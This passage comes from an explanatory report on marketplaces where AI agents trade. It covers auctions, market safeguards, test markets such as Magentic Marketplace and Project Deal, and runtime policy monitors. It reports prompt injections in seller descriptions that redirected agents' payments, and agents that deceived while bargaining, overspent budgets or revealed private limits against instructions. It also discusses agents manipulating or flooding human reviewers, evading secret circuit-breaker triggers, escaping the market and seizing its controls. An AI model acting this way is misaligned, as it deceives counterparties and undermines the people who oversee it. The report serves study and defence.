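Hubs would have a reason to ask for too much if they received whatever they asked for, so *Agent Exchange* proposes a second-price rule, like the one in the land auction. Suppose three hubs offer equally good rooms for 540, 570 and 590 euros. The first hub wins and receives about 570, the price of the next-best offer. It would gain nothing by asking for 560, and might lose the job to a rival that asks for 550. The family pays about 30 euros more than the lowest bid, but the bids would probably have been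 higher if hubs received what they asked for. The rule is harder to apply when the rooms differ. The paper sets the payment at the second-highest score plus a small increment, and someone still has to convert that score, which combines price, quality and speed, into euros.

The paper's example is a business trip to Beijing with a budget of 3,000 dollars. The winning hub offers flights and a hotel for 2,150 dollars plus a fee of 215. Another offers a trip for 2,800 dollars, but its 336-dollar fee brings the total to 3,136, which is over budget. A third offers first-class flights and a luxury hotel for 5,500 dollars before fees. If the budget were only one factor in the score, a traveller who gave enough weight to comfort could end up with the 5,500-dollar trip. To enforce the budget as a constraint, the exchange has to remove every bid whose total, including fees, exceeds it before ranking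 the rest.

The hub also has to divide its earnings among its agents. Yang and colleagues suggest the Shapley value, which pays each agent the average of what it adds across every order in which the team could form. Suppose a search agent alone produces 2 euros of value, a booking agent alone produces nothing, and together they produce 10. If the search agent comes first, it adds 2 and the booking agent adds 8. If the booking agent comes first, it adds nothing and the search agent adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives the search agent 6 euros and the booking agent 4.

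Yang and colleagues have tested the idea only in simulation, using 1,350 runs that matched agents with tasks. On a quality scale with a maximum of 1, the auction scored 0.934, fourth among five methods, while picking agents at random scored 0.929. The small gaps are unsurprising because the simulated agents copied ten real software tools that all had success rates above 95%, so almost any choice worked. Yang and colleagues credit the auction with the highest robustness, but by their own figures two simpler methods gave steadier results across market conditions. The simulation also assumed that agents describe their abilities honestly, so it could not show whether the auction gives them a reason to be honest.

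### The same room through ten steps

*Capability-Priced Micro-Markets* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market designed for very small purchases, in which buyers and sellers negotiate directly, without a central auctioneer. One answer from a language model might be worth a tenth of a cent, while a conventional payment can cost 20 to 30 cents to process.

The design has ten steps. To book the third night, the family's assistant would look up hotel agents in a registry (discover) and drop the unsuitable ones (pre-screen). It would send the others its requirements and its maximum price (negotiate-request), and they would reply with quotes and guarantees (negotiate-response). The assistant would choose a quote, say 560 euros, and agree on binding terms with the hotel (bind), and the money would go into escrow (commit). The hotel would then provide the room (execute), software would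 compare the stay with the terms (verify), and the escrow would pay the hotel or refund the family (release). The system would record the outcome and update both sides' reputations (audit).

The verification step suits software better than hotels. In a sample contract from the paper, the seller guarantees an answer within 100 milliseconds and takes 5% off the price for every 10 milliseconds of delay, so an answer after 130 milliseconds would cost 15% less. Secure hardware can measure the delay and sign the result, but it can't tell whether a hotel room was quiet. The family's assistant would find this market more useful for small tasks, such as paying another agent a fraction of a cent to look up a hotel's extra fees.

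Announcing a maximum price is also risky. In the paper's sample negotiation, the buyer says it will pay up to 0.005 and the seller quotes 0.003, but a seller with no rivals could quote 0.005. The family would do better to keep its 600-euro limit private. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when both sides hide their limits, some worthwhile deals fail. Huang and colleagues argue that this loss shrinks as more agents join. That fits earlier results about large markets, but their proof of the main theorem is only a sketch and assumes that agents learn about each other in an idealised way.

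The paper shows a market simulator and mentions open-source code, but its implementation plan still begins with a prototype. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the design works in very large networks.

### Small orders, large losses

A marketplace could handle every sale correctly and still fail as a whole. Suppose ten thousand families use assistants built on the same model, and all the assistants read the same false report of a rail strike. Each cancels a hotel room, as its family allows, so no family's monitor blocks the cancellation. The town's hotels lose their bookings within a minute and cut their prices, which prompts other assistants to cancel and rebook.

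Something similar happened to US shares on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated this "flash crash" together and found that an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. People still dispute how much each group contributed to the crash. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev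 and colleagues warn that a crash like this could spread from a permeable agent market to the rest of the economy.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program nearly destroyed the brokerage firm Knight Capital. The SEC found that Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. New code accidentally triggered the function, and the software stopped recognising when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded about 397 million shares in some 4 million transactions, or roughly 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of each trade would have stopped almost none of them. According to the SEC's order, Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about 3.5 billion dollars in 80 stocks, and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars' worth of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than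 460 million dollars. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with another trading company, Getco.

Knight had warnings that morning but no control that would automatically stop its orders. Its system sent employees 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them on arrival. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool but had not linked it to order entry, so exceeding the firm's capital limit did not stop orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

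The SEC had already adopted rule 15c3-5 against this in 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. They must block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition over a short period. Knight paid a $12 million fine for breaking the rule, in the first case the SEC brought under it, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule*.

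Knight's loss shows what can happen without such a check, but not how well the check works where firms install it. That is hard to measure, because when a broker stops a runaway program at once, there is no loss to count. The checks also delay every order, and a limit that is too low will block legitimate trades on the busiest days. A short delay seems well worth it for a program that can lose 10 million dollars a minute. An agent marketplace could copy the rule by limiting the total that each owner's agents commit to over a few minutes, as well as what each agent may spend at once.

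### Rules for the whole market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a broader set of safeguards for agent markets in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Krier, who imagined agents bargaining over diesel fumes, is a co-author. They worry about crashes, and that many limited agents could combine their skills into a system as capable as a general AI, which nobody would have designed or tested as a whole. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

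To enter the market, an agent would need a digital identifier that nobody can forge, recorded in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Agents created by other agents would need one as well. The market could then apply a limit of 100 requests a minute to the owner, who could otherwise get around it by launching fifty more agents. A scheme that gives every person equal credits would also need proof that each account belongs to a different person, so that nobody could claim more than one share. *Virtual Agent Economies* points to existing systems that check this, including Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. But identity rules can't prevent the wave of hotel cancellations, because those ten thousand assistants have different owners.

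Taxes could discourage some behaviour that harms others. In one of the paper's examples, agents search a shared database. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for the others, so it would pay a high fee, while an agent that adds something new would pay little. The paper also suggests a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on economists' proposals to tax financial trades. Like a hotel's charge for each quote, it would discourage needless messages, but only from agents that respond to costs. Knight's software kept trading while it lost millions, so an extra cent per order would not have stopped it.

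Collusion is harder to deal with because it can happen without any agreement. Open agreements at least leave traces. In the auction for the family's room, the hubs that asked for 570 and 590 euros could agree to ask for 599 instead. The winner would then receive 599 euros instead of 570 and could share the extra 29 with them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in a circle, which could expose the payments to the losing hubs.

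Earlier economic research cited in the paper shows that pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high just by watching each other. Suppose two hotels share 20 guests a night and each room costs 60 euros to provide. At 100 euros a room, each hotel sells ten rooms and earns 400 euros. If one cuts its price to 95, it takes all 20 guests and earns 700 that night. The other hotel's program then responds, both prices fall to 70, and each hotel earns 100. The hotel that cut its price earned an extra 300 euros for one night but earns 300 less than before on every night that follows. Programs that learn from such episodes may settle at 100 euros without exchanging a message or a payment. Each price is legitimate by itself, and an investigator would struggle to distinguish this from a town where hotels are expensive to run.

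The paper proposes circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop trading when there is sudden trouble. A jump in the number of transactions, for example, might first lead to higher charges or request limits for the fastest agents. In a serious case, the system would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had worked out what was wrong.

Finance offers some evidence that pauses help. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Since 2013, US exchanges have also used price bands, which prevent shares in most large companies from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds,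 trading in that share stops for five minutes.

Pauses can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused almost 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. With so many prices frozen, traders found it harder to work out what the baskets were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Many observers thought investors rushed to sell before the limit took effect. On 7 January the markets closed after less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

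Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret, because capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy would also make it harder for agents to rush out of the market before a pause, but honest users couldn't plan for a pause either. If the market stopped after the family's assistant had cancelled one room but before it had confirmed another, the family might have nowhere to sleep. Any market with secret triggers therefore needs a rule for half-finished deals, such as letting agents complete or reverse exchanges they have already begun.

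### Keeping the market apart

The safest agent market described in *Distributional AGI Safety* would have no connection to the internet, the financial system or critical infrastructure. Without those connections, it couldn't book the family a room. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so could also let a failure spread outside the market or let a dangerous system escape.

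Tomašev and colleagues favour a market with a limited number of known channels that operators monitor and can close. Agents would get outside data through approved connections, and people would verify payments and other consequential outputs before they took effect. They doubt that the human check would be enough, since agents could manipulate the reviewers or send them too much to read. Even with honest agents, the volume would strain human review. If a million bookings a day each took 30 seconds to review, the work would occupy more than 1,000 people full time, so reviewers would have to concentrate on irreversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing several designs on narrow, controllable uses first.

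These safeguards also concentrate power in whoever runs them. A company that controlled the directory of agents could keep its competitors out, and an attacker who gained control of the circuit breaker could shut down trade. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, including the risk that a powerful group of agents might take over the controls. They call for ways to hold the operators accountable but do not specify any. One option would be to have different bodies admit agents, pause trading and hear appeals. But if a pause needed several signatures, it might come too late to stop a crash that lasts minutes.

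## Trying agents in a test market

Researchers can test how agents trade before anyone gives the agents real money. They write a shopping request for each buyer's agent and a price list for each seller's, set private price limits for both sides, and let the agents search, talk and pay with play money. Because the researchers set the limits, they can calculate the best deal each buyer could have made and compare it with the deal the agent got. They can't do this in a real market because sellers don't reveal the lowest price they would accept.

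### A town full of Mexican restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran a test market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. One version of the market sells Mexican food and another sells contractors' services. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers value a complete order at twice its average price and an incomplete order at zero. If a customer wants outdoor seating and a meal that costs 20 dollars on average, they gain 22 dollars by getting everything for 18, but lose 15 by paying 15 at a restaurant without outdoor seating. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

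The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. When the agents had to write their own search queries, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the extras.

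Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Sonnet 4, and 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, although the economic case for agents assumes that they will compare far more sellers than a person would.

The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. These rates don't by themselves show that customers lost out, since the first offer may have been as good as the others. But the habit would give a hotel more reason to answer quickly than to lower its price. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it also partly explains the trouble with long lists, because an agent that talks to more unsuitable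 businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer early.

Newer studies have found related behaviour, although none reruns the restaurant market. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that frontier models fixate on the bids they already have instead of investigating other trading partners. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first price posted influenced the opening offers of traders on the other side, even though they had no need to match it. This differs from accepting the first offer, but it also rewards whoever moves first.

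In a further set of trials, some restaurants filled their descriptions with fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or prompt injections. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the ordinary sales tricks but showed some weakness to the more aggressive injections. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often redirected every payment to the cheating restaurant, and the fake awards and reviews also increased its sales.

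Sellers' agents may produce misleading advertising without anyone asking for it. *Toolflation* (2026) examined 20 markets in which seller agents compete for buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the sellers spontaneously distorted the markets with unsupported claims. So an operator can't assume that descriptions are accurate just because no seller intended to deceive.

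### Broken budgets and poor bargains

Early agents sometimes exceeded their budgets, even though a budget is easier to check than a restaurant's reputation. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property, using 50 products sampled from a set of 100 real ones. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each pair haggled for up to 30 rounds under five budgets, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right choice was to walk away.

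As a buyer, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Even OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, overspent in 2.7% of cases. Sellers sometimes sold below cost, with rates ranging from 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the weaker buyers also kept haggling until the rounds ran out, long after the seller had named a final price.

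Buyers also lost money while staying within their budgets. Those with plenty to spend tended to accept the first price below their limit, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite being told not to, and then paid more than the retail price. To reduce these losses, the agent doing the haggling could work with a target of 550 euros and ask the family before going higher, while the program that enforces their 600-euro cap uses the true figure.

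All nine of those models are now old. The closest retest on models from 2026 is *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which put 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each. The opponent was a program with a limit known to the researchers, so differences in the results came from the models being tested. Seven models committed no serious violations, such as going past their own limit, and the worst model committed them in 2.1% of its negotiations. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 never made a deal. The format was stricter than the free conversation in the study by Zhu and colleagues, so better models may not account for the whole improvement.

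The quality of the bargains still varied widely. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, reached a deal in at least 95% of the negotiations where one was possible. But Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain for its side, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured only 52%. If the family would pay 600 euros and the hotel would accept 500, their prices would differ by about 17 euros, and both would be comfortably under the cap. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, half as much as a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room at each offer.

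Agents can also lose value by taking too long to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible value. When the study applied a penalty for delay, that share fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for an ideal bargainer. The agents took about three rounds on average, while the ideal bargainer needed 1.25.

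Agents often make misleading statements to each other while bargaining. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries, with 320 trials per model. In some trials only one side knew the other's limit. A separate model graded that side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, and average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it for $1.95 and called that a fair price.

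The deception didn't lead to better deals. The side with more information usually got the worse price because it conceded too much to an ambitious opening offer from the side that knew less. When only the seller knew both limits, for example, Opus 4.7 buyers captured 69% of the gain. That may not last, since agents made better deals and became less honest when the researchers trained them to earn more.

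### Sixty-nine employees and a broken bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real belongings, so it could test whether people were happy with what their agents bought, which play money can't show. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in interviews of under ten minutes what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. Each had 100 dollars to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled in a Slack channel and closed deals without human approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, including one for a snowboard the buyer already had, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

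Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, which is a large difference because participants in the real run averaged 5.4 deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

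Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to its prices or its chance of a sale. A family with a weak agent may therefore not be able to compensate with better instructions.

Participants didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is fair. Complaints in opposite directions can cancel out in such an average. The 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other provide a better test. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that many could tell the difference.

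Zhu and colleagues found a similar inequality with older models. A buyer with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, and a seller with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. A family that books one trip a year might reasonably ignore such small sums, but a shop that sells thousands of items through a weak agent could lose its whole margin. Each study compared models from a single period, so neither can show whether the gap will narrow as cheap models improve, though Zhang and colleagues found that it persisted among 2026 models.

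### One agent each, or one for everybody

Buyers and sellers have opposed interests, but people also use agents to share things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better when each person has their own agent or when one agent, the coordinator, serves everyone. The study used five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement.

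Separate agents did worse than a coordinator in all four settings. In one, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never did anything.

The setting closest to the family's trip involves groups of four to 16 people who share a food order with a spending cap or split the cost of lodging. In each scenario, one person has a special request. Suppose four friends book a house for 600 euros, and one offers to pay 210 so the others pay 130 each. The coordinator honoured requests like this about twice as often as the separate agents did. The usual problem was timing. The request reached the agent that made the booking in at least 94% of completed team runs, but that agent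 had read it before paying in only 47% to 67% of them. In the house example, an agent that pays too early splits the cost into four shares of 150 euros, and a spending cap would not prevent this.

Blocking payment until the agent had read its pending messages did help. When the researchers reran the failed attempts with software that enforced this, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the attempts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, compared with 30%. Letting only one lead agent pay worked no better than rerunning the attempts unchanged.

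The coordinator also doesn't always do better than separate agents. When agents scheduled urgent patients at a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Some groups can't use a coordinator because it has to know everyone's wishes. Friends sharing a house may accept that, but a family and a hotel would not.

### Checking each sale before it counts

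In *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the whole test market works through checks of this kind. Agents can propose offers and purchases, but a platform checks each proposal against the market's rules and current stock before it takes effect. The platform also records the proposal, the decision and the result, so researchers can replay a transaction and see where it went wrong.

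The environment supports many buyers and merchants at once, but most of the published results come from testing one model at a time against programs that follow fixed rules. Ten models from 2026 each attempted 200 tasks covering the stages of a sale, and 60 more that involved searching 785,022 listings. Average scores ranged from 65.9% to 85.6% on the sale tasks and from 56.1% to 91.4% on the search tasks. In a separate trial with five buyers and five merchants, run once with one family of models, the agents made five trades that achieved 97.8% of the best possible total value. This shows that such a market can work, but it is little evidence of how often it will.

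The platform can't catch a poor choice among products that meet the rules. In one task, the buyer's agent had to find a product for at most 140 dollars with a warranty of at least 12 months, and to put quality first among those that qualified. Two products qualified, one costing 91 dollars with a quality score of 82 and the other costing 108 dollars with a score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. The purchase broke no rule, so the platform allowed it, and the agent lost marks only in the later scoring.

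Another agent bought a cheaper, well-reviewed product instead of one that met a required safety check. That sale also went through, because the platform had no rule that made the safety check a condition of the purchase. The platform did stop a merchant's agent from sending a message that contained the buyer's exact private budget, which it could recognise as a forbidden figure.

### What to measure, and what a rule can stop

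A trial should record what each side gained, because a count of completed deals doesn't distinguish good bargains from bad ones. It should also record how the agents reached each deal, because the final state doesn't always reveal a failure. In the 200-task test by Fan and colleagues, agents fell short of full marks in 861 runs, and 99 of those runs ended in the same final state as a fully successful run.

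A test should record both how often the agent tries to exceed its budget, which measures the agent, and how often such a purchase goes through, which measures the check. Even if an agent never overspends in 1,800 independent trials, its true rate of overspending could be as high as one in 600, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At a million bookings a day, that rate would mean more than 1,600 breaches daily, which a program that compares the price with the budget could prevent.

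To measure manipulation, researchers can run the same market with honest and dishonest descriptions and compare how much money goes to those who wrote the dishonest ones. To measure the gap between strong and weak agents, they can give both the same instructions and the same goods, as Anthropic did. Asking users isn't enough, because users who see only their own deal have little to compare it with.

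Many of the failures in these trials have a matching rule, but each rule leaves something out.

| Failure | Rule that could stop it | What the rule would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays more than the budget | Refuse any total above 600 euros, fees included | Paying 590 euros when the hotel would have taken 520 |
| The agent sells below cost | Refuse any price below the seller's minimum | Selling for one cent more than the minimum |
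| The agent reveals its limit | Block messages that contain the figure | A hint that money is no problem |
| The agent takes the first offer | Require three quotes before payment | Choosing the worst of the three |
| The agent pays before reading a friend's request | Block payment while messages are unread | Reading the request and ignoring it |
| The agent believes in an invented award | Show only awards that the platform has verified | Trusting flattering reviews that nobody can verify |

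The family could lower the cap to try to prevent poor bargains. A limit of 550 euros would prevent the 590-euro booking, and the agent might then get the room for 520. But if the hotel's minimum were 560, the same limit would block a deal the family wanted. No fixed cap prevents every overpayment and permits every worthwhile deal, because the right cap depends on a minimum that the hotel won't disclose.

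## Writing a constraint that a machine can check

A program that checks an assistant's actions can guarantee "never spend more than 2,000 euros" but not "make sure the hotel returns our deposit." It can calculate whether a payment would exceed the limit before allowing it, but when it has to approve a booking, it has no way to determine whether the hotel will return the deposit. Even an enforceable rule must still be translated from ordinary language into code. AI systems can do this in minutes, but they make mistakes that are hard to spot.

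### Rules that a monitor can guarantee

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the simplest reference monitor, which watches a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. The monitor can base its decision only on the run so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

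One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches to a state that blocks only sending, so it has to store just one fact: whether a file has been read. But whoever writes the rule must list every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. For the family's assistant, the list would have to include the comments box on a hotel's booking form.

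"The hotel eventually returns the deposit" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must eventually happen. However long the family has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can then block everything the seller's program tries to do except provide the service, but it can't make the program provide it, because the program may stop running.

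A deadline makes the promise checkable. If the hotel must return the deposit within 14 days, a program can check on the fifteenth day whether it has. But halting a program doesn't produce the money. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a waiting period after a failed login, because it can refuse new logins until the period ends. It can't enforce delivery within a set time, because it can't stop the deadline from passing. Software can still respond to a missed deadline with an action it controls, such as withholding the hotel's next payment.

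### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied "edit automata", monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete, much as databases handle transactions.

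Suppose a program that does anything must record an audit entry at some point. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this rule, because the first action breaks it until the entry appears, and the entry may never appear. An edit automaton holds back all the program's actions until the program requests the entry, then releases them together. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every computable rule that permits doing nothing and has a property they call renewal. A rule has this property if a run that never ends obeys it exactly when the run keeps reaching points at which the actions so far obey the rule.

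The method fails when the program needs a real answer from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to really send it. The family might want a rule that the assistant buys both the train tickets and the hotel room or neither. A monitor could hold back the ticket purchase until the assistant also requests the room, but the railway might then accept and the hotel refuse. The monitor can enforce the rule only if the railway or the hotel offers a reservation that the family can cancel for free.

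### Secrets and the runs that never happened

Neither kind of monitor can check the rule "Secret data must not influence this message", because the rule concerns a set of possible runs and a monitor observes only one. Suppose the family's private limit for a room is 600 euros and the assistant offers the hotel 540. If the assistant would have offered 540 whatever the limit, the offer reveals nothing about it. If the assistant always offers 90% of the limit, a hotel that knows this can work out the 600. The message is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the monitor would need information about what the assistant would have offered with a different limit, such as 500 or 700 euros.

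Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule. For example, a monitor could block all messages to hotels once the assistant has read the limit, which would keep the limit secret but stop the assistant from haggling. Blocking only messages that contain the figure 600, as the platform tested by Fan and colleagues did with a buyer's budget, allows haggling but also lets the 540 through. Enforcing a stricter rule never breaches the original one, but the strictest rule forbids everything.

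### The budget as a formula

The family's cap is a safety property if it applies at every moment of the trip. Before each booking, the monitor checks that:

*money spent + pending commitments + new charge at its worst-case fee ≤ 2,000*

Suppose the family has spent 900 euros and has 400 euros in unpaid reservations. The assistant requests a room for 650 euros, and fees can add up to 3%. The room could cost 669.50 euros, so the total could reach 1,969.50, and the booking passes. A room for 680 euros would fail, because the total could reach 2,000.40.

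When the monitor allows the 650-euro booking, it has to add 669.50 to the pending commitments in the same step. Otherwise two requests for rooms at that price could arrive together, each pass against the old total of 1,300, and commit the family to as much as 2,639 euros. If the hotel later charges 660, the program records that amount as spent and frees the other 9.50. The formula also depends on the 3% being a maximum. A local tax that nobody recorded could push the real cost over 2,000 even though every check passed.

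"The trip costs at most 2,000 euros after refunds" is a different rule, because a total that is too high today can still come down. Suppose the assistant has booked the 650-euro room and then finds a better one for 600. Booking the new room before cancelling the old one would briefly raise the total to 2,587.50, so the monitor blocks the booking, even though the family would end up at 1,918. The assistant must cancel first and risk losing both rooms, unless the family writes an exception for swaps.

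The budget must also apply to any other agents the assistant hires. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, include the remaining budget in the restrictions that one agent passes to another, and each handover can only keep or tighten them. With 700 euros left, the assistant could give a hotel-booking agent at most 700. If it hires two agents at once, it has to divide the money between them, since two limits of 700 would allow 1,400 euros of spending.

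Tripathi and colleagues also treat spending the whole budget without producing a usable result as a violation. As the money runs low, their system restricts the agent to steps that produce a usable partial result. In their evaluation, agents completed 86.9% of tasks, and the system intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated a policy. That rate is too low for a spending cap, since it misses about one violation in 20.

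### Limits, permissions and duties

A numerical limit is the simplest form of policy, but it covers only quantities that someone has thought to count. Permission rules can also specify who may do what, and to which thing. Such rules can be written in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services that *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses to control agents. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids a kind of request, sometimes under conditions. A request passes if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The family could permit hotel bookings that keep the total within 2,000 euros and forbid bookings at three hotels it dislikes. The assistant couldn't book those hotels at any price, and it couldn't rent a car either, because no rule permits that.

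The wording of a rule matters most when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes prohibitions, which block an action while a condition holds, from preconditions, which block it until a condition holds. If the program can't find out the hotel's fee, the prohibition "Refuse if the total exceeds 2,000" allows the booking, because nothing shows that the total is too high. The precondition "Book only if the total is known to be at most 2,000" blocks the booking because the total is unknown.

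Limits and permissions don't describe what an agent must do after an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, by Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), presents AgenticRei, a system that adds such duties. Deontic logic is the logic of permission and duty, and AgenticRei uses four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which waive an obligation. In one example, a payments agent may not make high-value payments by itself. Approval from a named treasury authority overrides the prohibition, but the payment then creates an obligation to file a report within 15 days. A dispensation waives that obligation if the other party belongs to an exempt class.

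AgenticRei also lets rule authors state which of two conflicting rules takes priority, whereas in Cedar a forbid rule always wins. A rule can cover a whole class, such as health records, including record types added later. The prototype made each decision in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, but it only simulated checking the digital signatures on approvals.

The limit that Schneider found applies to any obligation to do something later. AgenticRei can record the duty, track its deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't make the agent act. The monitor can perform some duties itself, however. If the family wants a message about every non-refundable booking, the monitor can send it before releasing the booking, as an edit automaton would. A duty that arises only later, such as collecting a receipt at checkout, still depends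 on the agent.

### From a sentence to a rule

AI agents can write these rules quickly. In *ActPlane* (2026), a team of agents turned 607 written policies into working code in 34 minutes. But working code may not mean the same thing as the original sentence, and three other studies measured how often it does. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translated rules into Rego, a widely used policy language. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) translated requirements into Cedar. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) used a US government standard that stores policies as a graph.

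| Study | Material | What counts as correct | Comparison methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
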